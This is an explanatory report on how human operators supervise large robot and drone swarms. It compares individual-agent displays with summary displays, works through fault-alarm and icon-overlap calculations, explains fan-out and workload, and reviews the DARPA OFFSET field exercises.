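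Hidden agents are also easy to forget. If the operator filters out all the drones that are working normally, and one then develops a fault that the software doesn't recognise, nothing on the screen changes. A permanent label such as "187 drones hidden" would remind the operator that they exist but wouldn't show where they are. Dimming is safer in this respect because the drones stay visible, though they still cover other objects.

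The software has to decide which agents are exceptions, and even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose four of 800 drones are faulty, and the detector catches 90% of faulty drones but also flags 1% of healthy ones. On average, it will highlight 3.6 faulty drones and about 8 healthy ones, so only 31% of the highlighted drones will be faulty. Twelve drones are still much easier to inspect than 800, but after several false alarms in a row, the operator may stop inspecting the highlighted ones.

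A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms and miss more faults. An operator using a display that shows each drone has some chance of noticing a fault that the detector missed, but has no such chance if the display hides every drone that has no alarm.

### Can automatic alarms replace watching?

If people are poor at spotting failing robots, leaving the job to software may lose little. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses data common swarm robots can easily collect and needs little explicit knowledge of the task. In simulation, it performed well whatever the share of faulty robots. Software can also check every robot continuously without fatigue, which no operator can do with hundreds of dots.

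This argument seems right for faults that designers can anticipate, such as a dead battery, a lost radio link or a worn motor. A good alarm should detect these more dependably than a person looking at a map. It also works with any display, so finding such faults is a weak reason to show every agent.

The argument is much weaker for unforeseen faults. A detector that looks for robots unlike their neighbours would miss a fault that affects all of them, such as dust slowly covering every camera. A robot under an attacker's control may behave normally by every measure the detector uses. When a faulty robot disturbs others nearby, an alarm may flag those robots and miss the faulty one.

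Whether dots would help with such faults depends on how the faults look. If the drones avoid a street they should search, an operator who knows the mission may realise something is wrong even though no single drone looks unusual. A heat map of where the drones have been might show this better than dots showing their current positions. If the drones fly normally but report wrong site values, neither display will reveal the fault.

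Operators could also inspect a few drones at random, including some that the software considers healthy, much as the Navy users spot-checked dimmed aircraft. If 10 of 200 drones share an unforeseen fault, a random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one. If only one drone is faulty, the chance falls to 10%. The operator would still have to recognise the fault, probably from camera pictures or sensor readings rather than a dot on a map.

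## At what size does showing every agent stop working?

Nobody has identified such a size, partly because "stop working" can mean several things. The icons may overlap until the operator can't tell them apart, there may be too many agents to check individually, or the operator may do the job worse than with a simpler display. Only the last is a limit on supervision. An operator choosing a site for 800 drones does no worse when two dots merge or one drone goes unchecked.

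### When do the icons overlap?

On the individual display of Roundtree and colleagues, each drone covers 64 square pixels, the area of a square 8 pixels wide. Two such squares touch if their centres are less than 8 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically. An icon is therefore clear of the others only if no other centre lies within a square of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 square pixels, around its own. If N icons lie at random in an area of A square pixels, that square contains about 256N ÷ A other centres on average, so:

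chance that an icon touches another ≈ 1 − exp(−256N ÷ A)

The table applies this to the circle that one collective searches, which has a radius of 254 pixels. The last column shows how much of the average icon stays visible when icons overlap.

| Agents in the circle | Icons that touch another | Share of circle covered | Visible part of average icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 2% | 99% |
| 200 | 22% | 6% | 97% |
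| 800 | 64% | 22% | 88% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 55% | 69% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 30% |

Half of the icons touch another at about 550 agents. At 2,500 agents, nearly every icon does, yet more than two-thirds of the average icon is still visible. The map would look messy, but an operator could probably still see where the drones were densest and which colour was most common.

Smaller icons overlap much less, because the overlap depends on the square of their width. If each icon were 4 pixels wide, the share of icons touching another at 2,500 agents would fall from 96% to 55%. On a 24-inch monitor seen from 60 centimetres, each icon would be about a tenth of a degree wide. The operator could still see it, but would find it harder to click on and might struggle to make out its colour.

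Doubling the screen's width and height while keeping the icons the same size would reduce overlap by the same amount, but it would not reduce crowding, because the drones would be twice as far from the point of gaze as well as from each other.

Zooming in by a factor of two also reduces the 96% to 55%, but leaves only a quarter of the map in view.

All these figures assume that the drones scatter at random. When drones gather, their icons overlap at much smaller numbers. If 100 of a collective's 200 drones are within 50 pixels of the hub, or about 100 metres on the ground, 96% of those 100 icons touch another, as they would with 2,500 drones spread over the whole circle. A flock that keeps its members apart has fewer overlaps than the table suggests, since roughly 3,000 icons would fit in the circle side by side. But each pixel represents almost two metres, so drones need about 16 metres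 between them to keep their icons separate, and drones at different heights above the same spot always overlap on a flat map.

A designer can also choose which icons go on top. If the software draws drones with a reported fault last, healthy drones can't hide them, no matter how many healthy drones there are.

### When can nobody check every drone?

Looking at each of 800 drones for one second would take more than 13 minutes, longer than a whole session in the experiment by Roundtree and colleagues. If every drone needs a one-second look once a minute, 60 drones take up all of the operator's time. At that number, only about 7% of the icons in a search circle would touch another, so the operator runs out of time long before the map fills up. An operator can follow even fewer drones continuously by eye, perhaps three or four.

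Whether this affects the operator's work depends on the task. Walker's viewers could often name the behaviour of 2,048 robots without checking any of them, but an operator who has to find one robot with a dead sensor may fail with far fewer robots.

### Why fan-out is not a display limit

In research on robot teams, *fan-out* is the standard term for the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. It mostly measures how independent the robots are, rather than the size at which showing every agent stops working.

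The idea depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work before it needs the operator again. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, trace the fan-out model to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. In its usual form:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a robot needs 5 seconds of attention and then works alone for 95 seconds, one person can handle 20 of them. If better software lets it work alone for ten minutes, the number rises to 121, with no change to the screen.

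The display affects fan-out somewhat, because finding the right robot is part of the interaction time. If clutter adds 5 seconds of searching to each interaction in the first example, fan-out falls from 20 to about 10. But someone who measured a fan-out of 10 couldn't tell from that number whether the cause was a cluttered map, a slow menu or a robot that kept getting stuck.

Fan-out also assumes that the operator deals with robots one at a time. Walker and colleagues point out that fan-out no longer applies when the operator treats the swarm as a single entity, because the operator's effort then need not grow with the number of robots.

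### Does workload rise with the size of the group?

Larger swarms are often harder to supervise, according to the research that Hunt and colleagues summarise. Harriott and colleagues (2014) linked larger swarms to higher workload even in fairly simple monitoring, because the operator sees more small movements and interactions. Kaduk and colleagues (2023) found that larger swarms tended to increase perceived difficulty, arousal and mental demand. The same group reported similar effects in 2024 when people managed several subswarms.

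Hunt and colleagues note, though, that workload often levels off or changes direction at some swarm size, depending on the task and the controls. Morrow and Zawodniok (2024) suggest that performance may improve up to a point as a swarm grows, then decline as operators tire. That would make sense if extra robots get more work done but also demand more attention. Hunt and colleagues cite *Determining effective swarm sizes for multi-job type missions* (Chandarana and colleagues, 2018) for the view that defining a universal manageable size is impractical.

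Of these findings, Harriott and colleagues' bears most directly on the display. If small movements cause the extra workload, a summary that hides them should reduce it. But a larger swarm can also be harder to supervise for reasons no display would remove, such as more failures or more decisions. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to show the larger swarm both as individual agents and as a summary. Higher workload doesn't necessarily mean worse results, since people can often work harder and keep up.

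In their experiments on vanishing drones, Hunt and colleagues varied the group size only from 4 to 24 and always kept every drone on the screen. They expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems than monitoring. For those jobs, the relevant number may be how many decisions reach the operator per minute, which need not grow with the number of drones on the screen.

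### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence on large groups comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA tested swarms in army training towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two commanders mostly took turns running a swarm of flying drones and small ground robots. The mission was to search buildings and to find and disable hazards.

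The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and used hand controllers to turn, enlarge or move a three-dimensional model of the town. The model avoided some problems of a flat map, such as drones at different heights hiding one another, and showed the sides of buildings.

Walker and colleagues made the vehicles small and unobtrusive in the interface because they expected commanders to work mainly with groups. Vehicles that shared a task appeared as a group inside a shaded volume that could show how densely they filled the space. Small coloured markers showed a vehicle's status. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment, radio connection and current task. A panel at the top of the view kept a running count of each type.

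To reduce clutter, the commander could also switch off whole classes of objects, and the software hid some less important objects until the commander came close. Where several vehicles were close together, a menu listed those near the pointer in order of distance, so the commander didn't have to hit a tiny icon exactly.

Most commands didn't require the commander to choose vehicles. The commander could order a search of a building in as few as two clicks, and the software would send five suitable drones, one for the roof and four for the sides.

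Walker and colleagues report that one commander controlled up to 226 vehicles, some of them virtual, though not all were working at once. On the day official visitors watched, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. Adams and colleagues report 103 different vehicles deployed after the team added 30 virtual ones. Both figures are running totals, so they don't show how many moving vehicles the commander watched at any one moment.

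*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports a similar ratio of vehicles to people for a second OFFSET system, in which each operator used gestures to control more than 150 real and virtual agents. Like fan-out, such a ratio depends on how much the vehicles do on their own.

### What the workload estimates can show

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted 60 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached that level, and the average was 46.6.

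The timing of the overload gives little sign that the number of vehicles caused it. The longest spell lasted four and a quarter minutes, on a day when the radio network kept failing, while the commander was trying to send orders to 30 virtual vehicles through a malfunctioning system. About half an hour later, the same commander was running more than 100 virtual vehicles, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Virtual vehicles need less rescuing than real ones because they never block one another's paths, but the comparison still suggests that a broken system can be more demanding than a large swarm.

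The pattern was similar on the visitors' day. Overload made up 16% of the estimates while the visitors were watching and 5% after they left, even though the team then added vehicles. The commander had reported very high stress at the start, and stress raises heart and breathing rates, so it may explain some of the apparent overload.

A more basic weakness is that these estimates don't include a measurement of visual workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an existing model of a different supervision task. A crowded view and an empty one therefore received the same visual score, and clutter could affect the estimate only indirectly, for instance by raising the commander's heart rate.

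One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. At one point that commander had to pick out virtual drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both commanders said that selecting particular vehicles added to their workload. So the same number of icons could be easy to work with when the commander only had to order a search of a building, but exhausting when the commander had to choose which five vehicles to send.

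Orders of the second kind became more common as a mission went on. Some vehicles had failures that the software missed but the commander could infer from their earlier behaviour, so the commander preferred to choose vehicles known to work. The difficulty of checking every member then limits supervision. Moving in close to deal with one vehicle also left less of the town in view. Walker and colleagues conclude that designers should probably build the controls for single vehicles first and add group commands as the automation becomes reliable.

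### What the exercises leave open about clutter

On the last day of data collection, a second team flew its own swarm in the other half of the town. The second team placed 181 vehicles in its launch area, while the first team had 140 real vehicles and later added 50 virtual ones. The commanders' displays also showed the other team's vehicles, so this may have been the most crowded view of the exercise. Yet the commander whose workload the researchers measured never reached overload.

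That commander worked at the same time as the other one, and they split their half of the town between them. The other team's vehicles were in a separate area, so the commanders could mostly ignore them. Adams and colleagues expect that workload would have risen if the two swarms had mixed. This fits the evidence from map searches that clutter near the target matters more than clutter elsewhere.

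According to one commander, the additional position data from the extra vehicles made the interface slow to respond. At another point in the exercise, positions were at least half a minute out of date, which the commander described as "flying blind". A display can therefore fail because the computer or the radio link can't keep up with the agents, even if the operator could.

Walker and colleagues say that hiding less important objects reduced clutter, and commanders issued an average of 147 commands per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in an earlier one. But the team had also improved the menus and mission plans, and the final exercise lasted longer, which gave the team more time to refine its procedures. Nobody measured how much the reduction in clutter contributed to the increase in commands.

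The exercises did not compare displays, and the interface showed both individual vehicles and group summaries, so its success does not support either kind of display on its own. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so someone new to it might cope with far fewer vehicles. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams said, "I'm not saying our work is a final solution".

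The vehicles' software dates from 2021 at the latest. Newer software could probably handle more of the failures that forced the commanders to choose vehicles by hand, which would let one person supervise more vehicles even with the same display.

### Where does the figure of 10,000 come from?

Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators can get a sense of which site is winning by watching individual drones stream towards a site, but that this advantage may disappear in collectives of more than 10,000. Every collective in their experiment had 200 drones, so the 10,000 figure is a conjecture, and they don't explain why they chose it.

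People using the individual display already did worse on most measures with 800 drones, though the displays differed in other ways too. The conjecture concerns one benefit that the dots still had at that size, so it also doesn't give the size at which the individual display starts to do worse.

The overlap formula gives the figure some support, but only for one particular map. If 10,000 drones filled a single search circle, their icons would cover 96% of it, and the operator would have trouble seeing any stream of drones inside. If the same drones spread over the whole map area of the screen, their icons would cover about a third of it, and streams might still be visible.

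The answer depends just as much on the designer's choices. With icons 2 pixels wide, 10,000 drones in one circle would overlap no more than 625 do at the present size. The operator couldn't comfortably click on such small dots or read much from them, but might see the swarm's movement quite well. The individual display would then work much like a heat map, and the choice between the two would matter less.

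### Has anyone varied both the display and the size?

None of the experiments described so far compared individual and aggregate displays at several group sizes. Hunt and colleagues varied the group size but not the display. Walker compared displays with 256 robots, Nunnally and colleagues with 30, and Roundtree and colleagues with 800 drones.

A summary display did as well as the full display with 30 and 256 robots and better with 800, but the type of task, rather than the number of robots, could explain the whole pattern. With 30 and 256 robots, people were mostly steering one swarm or predicting its outline, while with 800 they were choosing sites for four collectives, using icons that showed support more directly.

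*Extreme Scalability* (Haas, Fields and colleagues, 2009) tested only one swarm size. Sixteen Marines monitored a simulated swarm of 40 aircraft around a convoy while doing a second task on another screen. The swarm display always showed the aircraft from above, along with status lights and text messages. In some conditions, spoken messages, vibrations from a belt or both accompanied each change in status.

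| Signals | Average response time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.84 seconds | 27.4 |
| Visual and spoken | 1.55 seconds | 9.6 |
| Visual and vibration | 1.71 seconds | 10.9 |
| All three | 1.38 seconds | 11.4 |

The Marines recognised 99.9% of the signals, so the added cues made them faster rather than more accurate. These signals described the condition of the whole swarm or convoy, and a spoken "Dispersion Yellow" is as easy to hear with 4,000 aircraft as with 40. This suggests a way to avoid clutter for events that software can detect, but Haas and colleagues did not test whether the benefit grows with swarm size. Sound may also work less well outside the laboratory. The OFFSET commanders frequently ignored audio cues because they worked in noisy rooms and had to talk to other people.

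A direct test would give people the same site-selection task with, say, 50, 200 or 800 drones in each collective, switching the dots on or off and leaving the other icons unchanged. Researchers would then check whether the gap in performance between the two displays changes as the collectives grow. A fall in performance with the dots on wouldn't be enough to show a display limit, because the task itself might get harder or easier with size.

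Measuring such a change takes many more people than measuring a single gap. Roundtree and colleagues compared two groups of 28. To measure the difference between two such gaps with the same precision, an experiment with two displays and two sizes would need about 224 people if each person saw only one combination. Far fewer could be enough if everyone used both displays at both sizes, in an order that varied from person to person.
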